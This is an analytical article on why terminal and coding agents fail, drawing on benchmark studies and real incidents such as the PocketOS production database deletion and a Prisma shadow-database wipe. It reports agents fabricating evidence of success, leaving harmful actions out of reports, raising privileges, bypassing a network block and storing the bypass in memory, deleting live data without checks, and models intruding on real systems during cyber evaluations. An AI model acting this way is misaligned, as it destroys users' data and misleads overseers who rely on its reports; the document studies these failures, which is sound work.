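A real machine may already have a program that does most of an agent's task, even though nobody planted it there as a solution. Suppose an agent has to convert a scanned page to DjVu, a format for scanned documents. The machine has `cjb2` and `djvumake`, which make DjVu files, but the agent never looks for them and writes its own code to build the file.

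Unused programs may not be the reason a run fails, because agents often succeed without the tools that a person used. *TerminalWorld*, whose tasks come from recordings of people working at a terminal, compares the commands in agents' successful runs with those in a reference solution based on each recording. It measures overlap as the number of commands the two share divided by the number that appear in either, so two sets of four commands with two in common would have an overlap of 33%. The median in solved tasks was 21.4%. To extract a password from recorded network traffic, for example, the reference solution used `ettercap`, while successful agents used `tshark` and Python.

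Attributing failures to unused tools requires comparing failed runs with successful ones. If agents left specialist tools unused about equally often in both, this would do little to explain the failures. Even if agents skipped the tools more often in failed runs, the difficulty of the task could explain both the skipped tool and the failure. A task in an obscure field is more likely to need an obscure program, and the agent is also more likely to fail at it for other reasons.

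In 66.4% of failed runs in *TerminalWorld*, the agent followed a reasonable procedure but got a meaningful detail wrong. On one build task, it ran `make -f Makefile-v5` when the right command was `make build-v5`. An agent could likewise skip a specialist tool, nearly complete the task another way, and then make a mistake unrelated to the tool.

Researchers could settle the matter by repeating the failed tasks with one added sentence naming the tool and counting how many the agent then solves. They could also check whether the tool's name had ever appeared in the agent's context, since an agent that never saw `cjb2` failed at a different step from one that saw it and ignored it.

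### A short survey of the DjVu machine

An agent with the DjVu task has good reason to check what is installed, especially if it can't download a program or look up the format online. Agents in *TerminalWorld* could do neither, because their containers had no network connection. On a Debian or Ubuntu system with the DjVu programs installed from the standard package, four commands would be enough:

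| Command | What it would show |
|---|---|
| `compgen -c \| grep -i djvu` | Installed commands with "djvu" in their names, including `djvumake` |
| `dpkg -S "$(command -v djvumake)"` | The package that supplied it, `djvulibre-bin` |
| `dpkg -L djvulibre-bin \| grep /bin/` | Every program in that package, including `cjb2` |
| `man cjb2` | What `cjb2` does and how to run it |

The first command would miss `cjb2` because its name doesn't contain "djvu". The third finds it by listing the rest of the package. An agent could also find `cjb2` in the manual for DjVuLibre's *djvumake*, which mentions it as a program that produces suitable input.

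The manual for DjVuLibre's *cjb2* describes it as a "Simple DjVuBitonal encoder" (bitonal means pure black and white). It takes a PBM image or a black-and-white TIFF, so an agent with a PBM image can run `cjb2 page.pbm page.djvu` to produce a finished page. Many containers leave out the manuals to save space, but running a program without arguments often prints a short usage summary.

None of these commands changes anything on the machine, and an agent could run all four in one or two turns. They are also easy to think of, because the format's name is in the task and the agent can search for it. On the billing server, however, a search for "disk" or "space" would probably not find `billctl`, and a Linux machine can have more than a thousand commands to look through.

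A survey also only shows an agent what is available, and the agent can still fail to use it. The AppWorld agents surveyed their environment by running `cli --help`, which printed a short list that included the most useful command.

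## How a wrong assumption becomes a failed run

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied where agents' runs go wrong, which a pass rate doesn't show. They examined 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, of which 1,184 had failed. The runs covered 89 tasks and seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with each model run in three scaffolds. Pass rates for the 21 combinations of model and scaffold ranged from 19% to 45%.

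Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run. Two people then checked the labels for every failed run against its full record and decided the final ones. They agreed well on the causes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. But both seem to have worked from the same draft, which may have steered them towards the same answer. Zhao and colleagues also left out runs that crashed or timed out, so their results don't cover agents that were still working when time ran out.

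### Three moments in a failed run

Zhao and colleagues marked three moments in each failed run:

- The decisive error, which came at a median of step 7.
- Lock-in, the point after which the agent made no successful recovery, at about step 12.
- The first visible sign that something was wrong, at about step 16.

The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error usually came early. Sometimes a visible sign, such as an error message, appeared before lock-in, while the agent still had time to act on it.

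Most agents had far fewer than five steps to correct a decisive error. The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in within each run was one step, although the separate medians for the two events are about five steps apart. There was no gap in 39% of failed runs, while in 239 runs, about a fifth, it was longer than ten steps.

Both labels depend on hindsight. Lock-in means only that the agent did not recover, and Zhao and colleagues say that recovery may still have been possible. For example, an agent that saved its work in the wrong folder can usually move it at any later step. The short gap is therefore better evidence of how these agents behaved than of how long somebody else would have had to rescue the run.

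### What caused the decisive errors

Zhao and colleagues gave each decisive error one cause.

| Group | Cause | Share of failed runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of available information (57.9%) | False premise | 30.7 |
| | Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9 |
| | Misread a command's output | 4.4 |
| | Carried on despite contrary evidence | 4.1 |
| | Acted before basic checks | 3.7 |
| Lack of competence (32.8%) | Didn't know the field, tool or programming interface | 24.0 |
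| | Chose a reasonable plan but couldn't carry it out | 8.8 |
| Environment (9.4%) | Something outside the agent's control blocked it | 8.8 |
| | Other | 0.6 |

Misuse of available information was the largest group for all 21 combinations of model and scaffold. Its share ranged from 44% for Qwen3 Coder in the OpenHands scaffold to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4 in Terminus2.

These figures are evidence against the claim that agents fail mainly because they lack knowledge, but how strong that evidence is depends on what "available" means. In 23.4% of the failures, the agent forgot a requirement, misread an output or ignored contrary evidence, so it already had the relevant fact in its context. More documentation would probably not have prevented these failures, just as seeing a complete solution often did not help agents.

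False premises and premature actions account for another 34.4%. Many of these agents hadn't run a command that could have given them the situational knowledge they lacked. A good note about the machine might have worked as well.

The 24.0% for knowledge gaps is evidence against the rival claim that models already know more than enough commands. Newer models have probably closed some of these gaps, but 24.0% is still a large share for systems trained on so many manuals.

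The benchmark also leaves out the problem that matters most on the billing server, where the agent needs a fact that nobody has written down. Task designers meant each task to be solvable from its instruction and its container, so an agent could usually find the facts it needed. An important but undocumented folder would hardly ever appear among these causes, even if such folders often cause trouble elsewhere.

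### A change of directory that printed nothing

In one of the two cases that Zhao and colleagues describe in detail, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder whose history is tracked by the program Git. Git keeps its records in a hidden folder called `.git`. The agent started in `/app`, and at step 2 it tried to find the repository and enter it with one line:

`REPO_DIR=$(dirname "$(find . -name .git | head -1)"); cd "$REPO_DIR"`

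The shell runs the innermost part first. `find` searches the current folder and everything below it for `.git`, and `head -1` keeps the first result. `dirname` then removes the last part of that path, which leaves the folder containing `.git`, and `cd` moves there. The result depends on where the repository is:

| | Repository in `/app/site` | Repository is `/app` itself | No repository under `/app` |
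|---|---|---|---|
| `find` and `head` give | `./site/.git` | `./.git` | Nothing |
| `dirname` gives | `./site` | `.` | `.` |
| `cd` moves to | `/app/site` | `/app` | `/app` |
| Output on screen | None | None | None |
| Exit code | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column probably shows what happened. According to GNU coreutils' *dirname* (2026), the program's manual page, `dirname` outputs `.`, meaning the current folder, when a name has no slashes. The failed search left an empty name, which has no slashes, so `dirname` returned the current folder, a valid destination.

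The `cd` most likely succeeded, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as failing silently. The shell moved to the folder it was already in, and a successful `cd` normally prints nothing, so neither the output nor the exit code showed a problem. Printing `REPO_DIR` would not have revealed the mistake either, since `.` is also the correct value when `/app` is the repository. The agent could have run `git rev-parse --show-toplevel`, which prints the repository's main folder, or an error if the current folder isn't in a repository.

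Instead, the agent took the silence as success. Zhao and colleagues put lock-in at step 6, when the agent began setting up a Git branch. It then wrote every page of the site in `/app`. At step 23, it ran `git add -A` to record the pages, and the command failed with an error that the directory was not a Git repository.

The published record shows no output from two commands the agent ran at step 6, `git branch --show-current` and `git checkout -b main`. This is puzzling because, outside a repository, Git normally prints the same error for both that appeared at step 23. If the error did appear at step 6 and the record omits it, the agent missed a plain warning 17 steps earlier, and this failure was much less silent than it looks.

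### A missing `sudo`

In the other case, Gemini had to create a folder called `/srv/shared` with particular access rules for a group named `research`. The agent assumed that it needed `sudo`, a program that runs a command with the powers of root, the administrator account. Its first three commands went as follows, with the third shortened:

| Step | Command | Output | What the agent concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
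| 1 | `sudo mkdir -p /srv/shared` | `sudo: not found` | It had no `sudo` privileges |
| 2 | `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research` | `sudo: not found` | It couldn't create `/srv/shared` |
| 3 | `mkdir -p /tmp/srv/shared && sudo groupadd research` | `sudo: not found` | It couldn't create folders in `/srv` or `/tmp` |

The message means the shell couldn't find the `sudo` program, which many containers don't include. If the agent had lacked permission to create the folder, `mkdir` would normally have printed "Permission denied".

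The output at step 2 also showed that the agent could create the folder. With `&&`, the shell runs the second command only if the first one succeeds. The shell looked for `sudo`, so `mkdir` must have succeeded, and `/srv/shared` already existed when the agent decided it couldn't create it. The agent made the same mistake with `/tmp` at step 3.

The agent was probably running as root all along. It eventually built the folder at `~/srv/shared`, where `~` stands for the user's home folder, and its final check showed the location as `/root/srv/shared`. On most Linux systems, `/root` is root's home folder. The agent could have checked this at step 2 by running `whoami`, which would have printed `root`, or `id -u`, which would have printed `0`, root's user number. Root doesn't need `sudo`, so the agent could have left the word out of every command and finished the job, instead of applying its access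 rules to the wrong folder.

Zhao and colleagues label this error a false premise, but a reader could just as well call it a misread output or, after step 2, ignored evidence. All three labels belong to the same main group, so the choice changes the 30.7% for false premises but not the 57.9% for the group. The three main groups can also overlap, although Zhao and colleagues describe them as mutually exclusive. Someone who thought the model didn't know that containers often lack `sudo` would call the same error a knowledge gap.

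### Correcting the false belief

A trajectory alone can't prove that an assumption caused a failure, because the agent might have failed anyway. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested for causation by correcting false claims and letting the agents continue. They ran four open-weight models on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to existing software. They used another model to extract every checkable claim about the task or the original code from the agents' reasoning. A run contained 191 such claims on average, and at least 9.6% of them were false.

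Claims about how the existing code worked were wrong more often (13.5%) than claims about what the task required (5.5%). In one run, DeepSeek-V3.2 had to make a program reject invalid settings for Redis, a database. It wrote a function to check the settings and claimed that the program would call the function automatically. The program called such functions only for top-level settings, so it never ran the check.

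Of the successful runs, 96.7% also contained at least one false claim. Some agents discovered the mistake from later output, and in other runs the finished code didn't depend on the claim. The newer models made more false claims than their predecessors because they reasoned at greater length. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made 60% more false claims than DeepSeek-V3.2 but completed 64 tasks, while DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 43.

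Wang and colleagues traced 127 of the 188 failed patches to false claims. Only about one in 26 false claims in the failed runs was to blame. They replayed these runs to just before the agent submitted its work, then sent it a message correcting the harmful claim. The agent fixed the linked defect in 89.0% of cases. But when they corrected all the harmful claims in each run, only 22 of the 188 failed runs passed, partly because other defects remained.

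The corrections also told the agent where to look, so some of the 89.0% may reflect a useful hint more than the removal of a false belief. Even so, the experiment is better evidence than labels alone that false beliefs cause defects. It also suggests that a reviewer can't simply look for false statements in a run, since most do no harm.

### Recovery after an error

In Zhao and colleagues' data, the agent recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) also reports similar error rates in successful and failed tasks when Claude Sonnet 4.6 operated the business software ServiceNow, so the pattern is not limited to Terminal-Bench. The agent generally recovered from individual command failures, and the tasks that failed were those where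 it made no progress.

Successful and failed runs differed much more in how the agent responded. Agents acted on at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs, but did so before lock-in in 37% of failed ones. This gap probably exaggerates the difference in attentiveness, because responses were counted throughout a successful run but only up to lock-in in a failed one. The first visible sign of a decisive error typically came after lock-in, so some agents in failed runs may have had nothing to respond to in time.

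Most agents kept working after lock-in. Zhao and colleagues sorted the failed runs by what the agent mainly did from then on and calculated each behaviour's share of all steps after lock-in.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs (%) | Share of steps after lock-in (%) | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped quickly | 18 | 4 | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24 | 39 | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15 | 29 | 17 |
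| Ran checks that couldn't change the result | 28 | 15 | 9 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Agents that repaired the wrong problem wasted the most steps. They had noticed that something was wrong but misdiagnosed it, and they based each new repair on the same misdiagnosis.

Letting such agents run more commands doesn't seem to help much. In *CodeTracer* (2026), raising the limit from 40 commands to at least 150 increased Claude Sonnet 4's pass rate from 38.0% to 41.7% and left GPT-5's at 47.1%. Agents did better when the researchers reran failed tasks with a diagnosis of the original error and no extra steps, although some might have passed on a second attempt anyway. Zhao and colleagues took 71.4% of their runs from the same collection, so the two sets of results are not independent.

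The table understates how common fabrication was, because it includes only runs where fabrication was the main behaviour. Agents claimed success and invented evidence for it in 26% of failed runs. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after lock-in, so Zhao and colleagues regard it as a response to failure rather than a cause. It still leaves the user with a false report when an honest one would be most useful.

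### Catching a failure while it happens

If decisive errors come early, a second model watching the run might catch them before lock-in. Zhao and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They took 600 runs, half of which had ended in failure, and showed the model only the steps up to a cutoff that varied between runs. Without telling it how the runs ended, they asked whether each had already passed lock-in.

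Its alarms were correct 82% of the time, but it missed most failures. Given only the task's name, it caught 18.2% of the cases where lock-in had passed. Adding the task's main requirements raised this to 28.8%. It flagged only 3.7–8.7% of failures before lock-in, so it mostly confirmed failures that had already happened.

The requirements helped most with errors that looked like normal work. Detection of neglected requirements rose from 3% to 22%, and detection of false premises from 15% to 32%. Problems with the environment were easier to spot from the agent's behaviour alone, and the requirements raised their detection only from 38% to 42%.

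Even with the requirements, the monitor had to judge from the agent's record and couldn't run `pwd` or `whoami` to check an assumption. A monitor with access to the machine might do better.

### How other studies classify failures

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) studied work closer to the billing server. The agents investigated simulated faults in ITBench, a benchmark of IT operations. Some of the faults were in Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines. The researchers labelled 310 runs by three models, using a list of 14 failure modes. A run could show several modes, so the percentages can't be compared directly with those of Zhao and colleagues, who assigned single causes.

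| Model | Mean recall (%) | Failure modes per failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.5 | 2.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.6 | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4 | 5.3 |

Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs showed fewer kinds of failure at once. It often noticed the right signals but stopped before checking them properly, and incorrect verification was 52% more common in its failed runs than in its successful ones. GPT-OSS-120B had more basic trouble and lost track of earlier parts of the conversation in 24% of runs, which Gemini-3-Flash never did. Kimi-K2 drifted from the task in about a quarter of its failed runs, for example by abandoning the original fault to debug its own investigation scripts after a minor error.

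Sebin and colleagues also compare failed runs with successful ones to separate fatal flaws from harmless ones. Repeated steps were mostly harmless. They appeared in over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs, and an administrator may well have to check the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering. The distinction is less clear for other flaws, such as incorrect verification, which the article calls fatal in one passage and recoverable in another. Even if a flaw is more common in failed runs, it may not have caused the failures.

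The main cause of failure can change with the model and the categories used to classify failures. *Meta-Task* (2026) attributes 47.3% of 146 failed terminal runs to lost context, where the scaffold's summary of earlier observations left out important constraints. Another 32.9% involved poor self-checks, which passed but missed cases that the real tests covered. Zhao and colleagues would probably have counted many of the lost constraints as forgotten requirements, a cause they found in only 14.9% of failures. Developers can reduce such losses by changing how the scaffold shortens the history, so it matters whether a failure is attributed to the agent's reasoning or to missing text.

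### Failures of late-2026 models

Most of the models that Zhao and colleagues studied date from 2025. Newer models complete more tasks, so their remaining failures may have different causes. More recent studies use other tasks and categories, so they can't show whether false premises are still the most common cause.

*LoLBench* (2026) provides some support for the missing-knowledge claim. It analyses 28 agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, making large changes to big software systems. The biggest problem was finding the code that needed changing, which received 30.9 units of blame on average, compared with 25.3 for editing it. When the request included a list of files and a specification of the programming interface, one of GPT-5.6 Sol's scores rose from 3.0 to 25.0. In a very large codebase, an agent may be unable to find everything it needs by looking around.

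Recovery also remains difficult. *ReTerm* (2026) trained a terminal agent to recover from errors and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The training helped with all five types of error studied, but except for misused commands, the agent still recovered from at most 32% of errors of each type. Misused commands may be easier to recover from because they often produce an immediate error message, whereas bad plans and inadequate checks usually don't.

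In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Each agent received a chain of 5 to 15 large programming requests and had to build on its own earlier code. The agents succeeded at 70.2% of requests that followed a success but only 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Earlier mistakes probably contributed to the gap, though some chains were also harder than others.

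In 52% of failed requests, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. Time was rarely the reason for stopping, since only 12% of failed requests came within five minutes of the limit. A report of completion was weak evidence of success. When the agent reported completion and no problems, 57% of requests had still failed, compared with 65% of all requests. This failure rate ranged from 26% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 82% for Grok 4.7. Unlike the fabricated successes that Zhao and colleagues describe, many of these reports followed real tests, but the agent had often written those tests itself, based on the same misunderstanding of the task.

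Some agents also had evidence of the fault and explained it away. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw a program return "not a number" where the documentation specified zero. It accepted the result because the older code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. In another task, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a library without being asked, which changed how the program handled two web requests. In a different run, the agent made the same upgrade but compared the program with the original version, noticed the change and reversed it.

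## Wrong assumptions on live systems

A live system can't be reset between attempts the way a benchmark container can. If an agent deletes a database, the data is lost unless somebody kept a backup, and even then the people who need it have to wait until it is restored.

An agent often can't see from the shell whether it is about to cause such a loss. It may not be able to tell whether a system is in production, meaning that customers use it, or is a test copy, whether anyone else shares it, or whether a backup exists. Suppose it finds this line in a settings file:

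`DATABASE_URL=postgresql://app@db-7.example.net/main`

The address would look the same for a live database and a test one. The agent can connect and list the tables, but developers often make a test database by copying the live one, so the tables may be identical too. Backups are usually on another machine or in an account with a hosting company. Even a list of them doesn't show that they work. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* calls a backup that nobody has restored "unverified".

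### The PocketOS database

PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. The fullest account from the company's side is founder Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted the next day.

An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the hosting company Railway. It needed an API token, which lets a program act on somebody's account, and found one in an unrelated file, where Crane had stored it for adding and removing web domains. The agent sent one request, and within nine seconds Railway had deleted the volume that held the production database.

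The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the people who came to collect their cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

The agent probably believed, wrongly, that the volume belonged only to staging, since it had no reason to delete production data to fix a staging problem. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed this without checking. That "confession" fits the events but isn't evidence of their cause. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation so far. The agent might well have written much the same thing to an angry user asking why the database was gone, whatever the cause.

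Before deleting the volume, the agent could have looked up its ID to see which environment and service used it. According to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, customers who deleted a volume from the company's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by a program took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs.

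Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and says that Crane's token had access to the whole account because the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice clear. Each seems partly right. A staging-only token should have prevented the deletion, but none of the ordinary tokens on Abdelwahab's list can be limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains.

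Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane reported that the deletion also erased the volume's backups, which matches Railway's documentation. Abdelwahab says that the backups only looked unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere. Railway did recover the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. Early articles that treat three months of records as permanently lost, such as Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, are therefore out of date. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover anything. Neither he nor the agent could have learned that a usable backup existed by running a command on his own machines.

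### A live database used as scratch space

In late July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, direct access to the production database of a personal website. The agent was supposed to repair the site's content and the database's schema (the structure of its tables), but within about ten minutes it had emptied the database.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), which quotes the developer's Reddit post, dates the loss to 28 July. A Russian news site covered the case on 30 July, so one report listed in that entry must be wrong to put the loss in early August. The Russian article, Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026), gives the most detail.

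The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in the database management tool Prisma that compares two versions of a schema. To work out what the schema should be, Prisma replays the project's recorded changes, called migrations, in a disposable "shadow" database. The agent used the option `--shadow-database-url`, which sets the address of the shadow database, and gave it the address of the production database.

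Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation, as Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on the company's blog. According to Antipov, the reset wiped all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Prisma then began rebuilding the tables from an outdated folder of migrations. Two tables missing from those migrations disappeared.

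Antipov says that the agent mistook production for a temporary environment. But it could have run the same command knowing the database was live, if it believed that something called `diff` only reads data. These mistakes call for different checks. The agent could have caught the first by comparing the database's address with the one the website used, or by listing the rows and finding real users. To catch the second, it needed Prisma's documentation, which warns against giving both databases the same address.

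The developer had let the agent run commands on the live database with full rights. A read-only account would have blocked the wipe under either explanation. Madden blames such losses mostly on database tools. That is fair for a tool that erases data without a confirmation prompt, but he was also promoting a new version of Prisma that needs no shadow database.

In this case the agent noticed the damage within minutes, stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content, partly from backups.

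### Folders that led somewhere else

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files on a Windows computer. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the agent had 11 repair jobs to do on software for analysing stock-options data, with instructions to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten jobs went smoothly. The eleventh was to rebuild a test copy called the "mirror", and the agent began by removing the old one.

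The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that points to another folder, so opening it shows the other folder's contents. These junctions pointed to the developer's live files. The clean-up followed the junctions and deleted both the live files and the mirror's own files, 55,550 in all, in 103 seconds.

TechRadar says that the agent didn't recognise the junctions as pointers. A Czech article, volny.centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, says that the agent wrote a Python script with protection against following symbolic links, another kind of pointer, but that this protection didn't cover junctions. This is plausible because Python's usual test for a symbolic link, `os.path.islink()`, returns `False` for a junction. If the Czech account is right, the agent had foreseen the danger but wrongly believed that its script could recognise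 every kind of pointer.

On Windows, the command `dir /AL /S` lists the junctions inside a folder and where each one leads. A trial run that counted the files without deleting them would also have exposed the problem, because the total would have been more than seven times the number in the mirror.

The developer had no backup elsewhere that could have restored the files. The Git repository was on the same computer, and the script deleted `.git/objects`, where Git stores the contents of files. Git could still list 7,221 file paths but could not restore the files. All of these articles rely on a Reddit post that the developer has since deleted, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, published on 25 September, says only that the agent "allegedly" deleted the files.

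Agents from other companies appear in similar reports. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, an unverified post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes losing about 240 GB of data after asking Codex to move some source code to another drive.

Some losses have little to do with what the agent knows about the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an agent that was testing whether a clean-up script would block deletion of the user's home folder. The script correctly flagged the folder as dangerous to delete, but the test's own clean-up step reused the same variable name and deleted the folder anyway.

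### Harmful responses to ordinary errors

The PocketOS agent's trouble began with an ordinary credential mismatch. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents behave after such errors when nobody is trying to trick them.

They ran agents in containers that simulated seven problems:

- a missing local file;
- a missing software package;
- a file the agent lacked permission to read;
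- a protected file that required administrator rights;
- a missing web page (the "404" error);
- a web page without the requested details;
- a website that refused further requests for a while.

The agents also did the same tasks without the errors. GPT-5 ran in four scaffolds, and the researchers did smaller sets of runs with other GPT models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20. The web pages were copies inside the container, and the agents' email tool only simulated sending messages.

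Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (64.9%) included at least one harmful behaviour of medium or high severity. The researchers defined 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, from searching unrelated files to weakening security settings. The table gives some of the counts for GPT-5, which varied widely between scaffolds.

| Error | Behaviour | Claw Code | Codex | HAL | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
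| Missing local file (18 runs each) | Accessed files outside the task | 12 | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Permission denied (18 runs each) | Raised its own privileges | 1 | 6 | 1 | 14 |
| Missing web page (120 runs each) | Probed or scraped other pages | 0 | 18 | 83 | 49 |
| Missing web page (120 runs each) | Contacted third parties | 0 | 40 | 65 | 8 |
| Missing web page (120 runs each) | Made false or unsupported claims | 2 | 80 | 2 | 1 |

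Web pages without the requested details led to only four such behaviours in 72 GPT-5 runs. Missing web pages made up more than half of GPT-5's runs with errors, so the 64.9% depends heavily on the mix of errors that the researchers chose. The figure does not mean that two-thirds of errors at work lead to harm.

The definition of harm is also broad enough to count behaviour that an agent planned but didn't carry out, and some of the labels are debatable. In the permission test, for example, the user asked for a summary of a file, and the agent could use `sudo` without a password. An agent might reasonably have taken that as permission to read the file.

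A language model assigned the labels. These matched expert judgement for 96.5% of the behaviours checked, but a second model's labels matched the first's on whether a run contained any harmful behaviour only 82% of the time. The comparison with 406 successful, error-free runs is more convincing, as the same method found one behaviour of medium severity in them and none of high severity.

Agents left about half of the medium- and high-severity behaviours out of their final reports, including 41.0% of those they carried out successfully. More reasoning effort did not reduce the rate of harmful behaviour. Runs with such behaviour were longer on average than other runs with errors, but Jha and colleagues found that stopping long runs would greatly reduce the agents' usefulness.

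One trial run had consequences outside the experiment. A GPT-5.2 agent was asked for a text file that didn't exist on a researcher's website. It assumed the file must be somewhere, found the researcher's GitHub account and read every text file there. One was a safety benchmark containing requests for bioweapon instructions. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account the agent was using, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security.

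A small pilot with Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code produced similar behaviour. In one run, the agent looked for a dataset that had never existed, got around a network block and saved instructions for doing so in a memory file that later agents would read. Its final report mentioned the bypass but not the saved instructions.

### Real systems taken for a simulation

An agent can also mistake a real system for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed,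 models gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations.

The three models involved interpreted their surroundings differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It continued in all four.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but concluded that it was in a simulation. It didn't recognise the organisations that certified the secure connections, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that the setting was staged.
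- An internal research model assumed that the machines it reached were simulated. Later it noticed that one belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

In Mythos 5's reasoning, background knowledge overrode the evidence. The certifiers and the date were both genuine, but they may have conflicted with the model's training data, which ended earlier.

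On the billing server, the owner's notes would fill a gap in the agent's knowledge. Here the instructions contained the false premise, so a model that trusted them was worse off than one that knew nothing about the network. The useful check was for the model to compare the instructions with what it could observe on the machine and stop when they conflicted.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, though it has an obvious interest in that conclusion. It also says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were not ideal behaviour. Only the newest model stopped, but Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that an in-depth analysis was still under way on 31 August.

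### When a check is worth the time

Checking every command would make an agent very slow. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong and how much harm the mistake would do.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that an agent is about to delete the wrong database, and that doing so would cause a 30-hour outage. The expected loss is

0.01 × 30 hours = 0.3 hours = 18 minutes

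A one-minute check that reliably reveals a wrong target is therefore well worth making. Thirty hours is roughly how long Crane had been waiting when he wrote his post, but the 1% is invented for illustration. Incident reports can't supply a real failure rate, because nobody counts the times an agent deleted the right database.

Few checks are perfectly reliable. If p is the chance of a wrong target, d the chance that the check would reveal it and L the resulting loss, then a check that takes time c pays when

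c < p × d × L

With the figures above, a one-minute check is worthwhile if it would reveal more than one in 18 wrong targets. Some checks fall below that threshold. When GPT-5 built a website in the wrong folder on Terminal-Bench, printing the folder's name would have shown the same value whether or not GPT-5 had found the repository, so d was zero.

If the owner can undo the deletion in ten minutes, the expected loss falls to six seconds, and a one-minute check is no longer worthwhile. This assumes that somebody notices the mistake while it can still be undone. An agent should therefore save its slower checks for commands that are hard to reverse or whose effects it doesn't know.

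The agent can learn some facts, such as why `old_backup` matters, only from a person. In the diary study by Murphy-Hill and colleagues, people estimated that getting an answer from a colleague took about seven minutes on average. That is well under 18 minutes, so the agent should ask before deleting the folder if it can reach someone who knows. The comparison also leaves out that the person who saves seven minutes by not asking may not be the one who needs last year's invoices.

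## Ways to supply the missing knowledge

An agent can ask a colleague about what it can't see on a machine. Researchers and developers have tried several other methods, which differ in what knowledge they supply and when.

| Approach | What it supplies | When |
|---|---|---|
| Written context | Facts and procedures that somebody has written down | Before or during the run |
| Learning by trial | Skill at working out how unfamiliar tools behave | In training |
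| Grounding and questions | Current facts about the machine, or what its owner knows | Just before an action |
| Changes to the environment | Clearer information and limits on damage | Before the run |

### Instruction files

Many code repositories now include an instruction file for agents, usually `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which the scaffold adds to the model's context. The file typically describes the project's layout, conventions, and the commands for building and testing it.

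*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared runs with and without these files. It tested four pairings of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, on two sets of Python tasks. The first set had 300 tasks from popular repositories in SWE-bench Lite, which had no instruction files. The second had 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had added their own. The agents worked with no file, a model-generated file or, in the second set, the developers' file.

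| Tasks | Instruction file | Change in success rate | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
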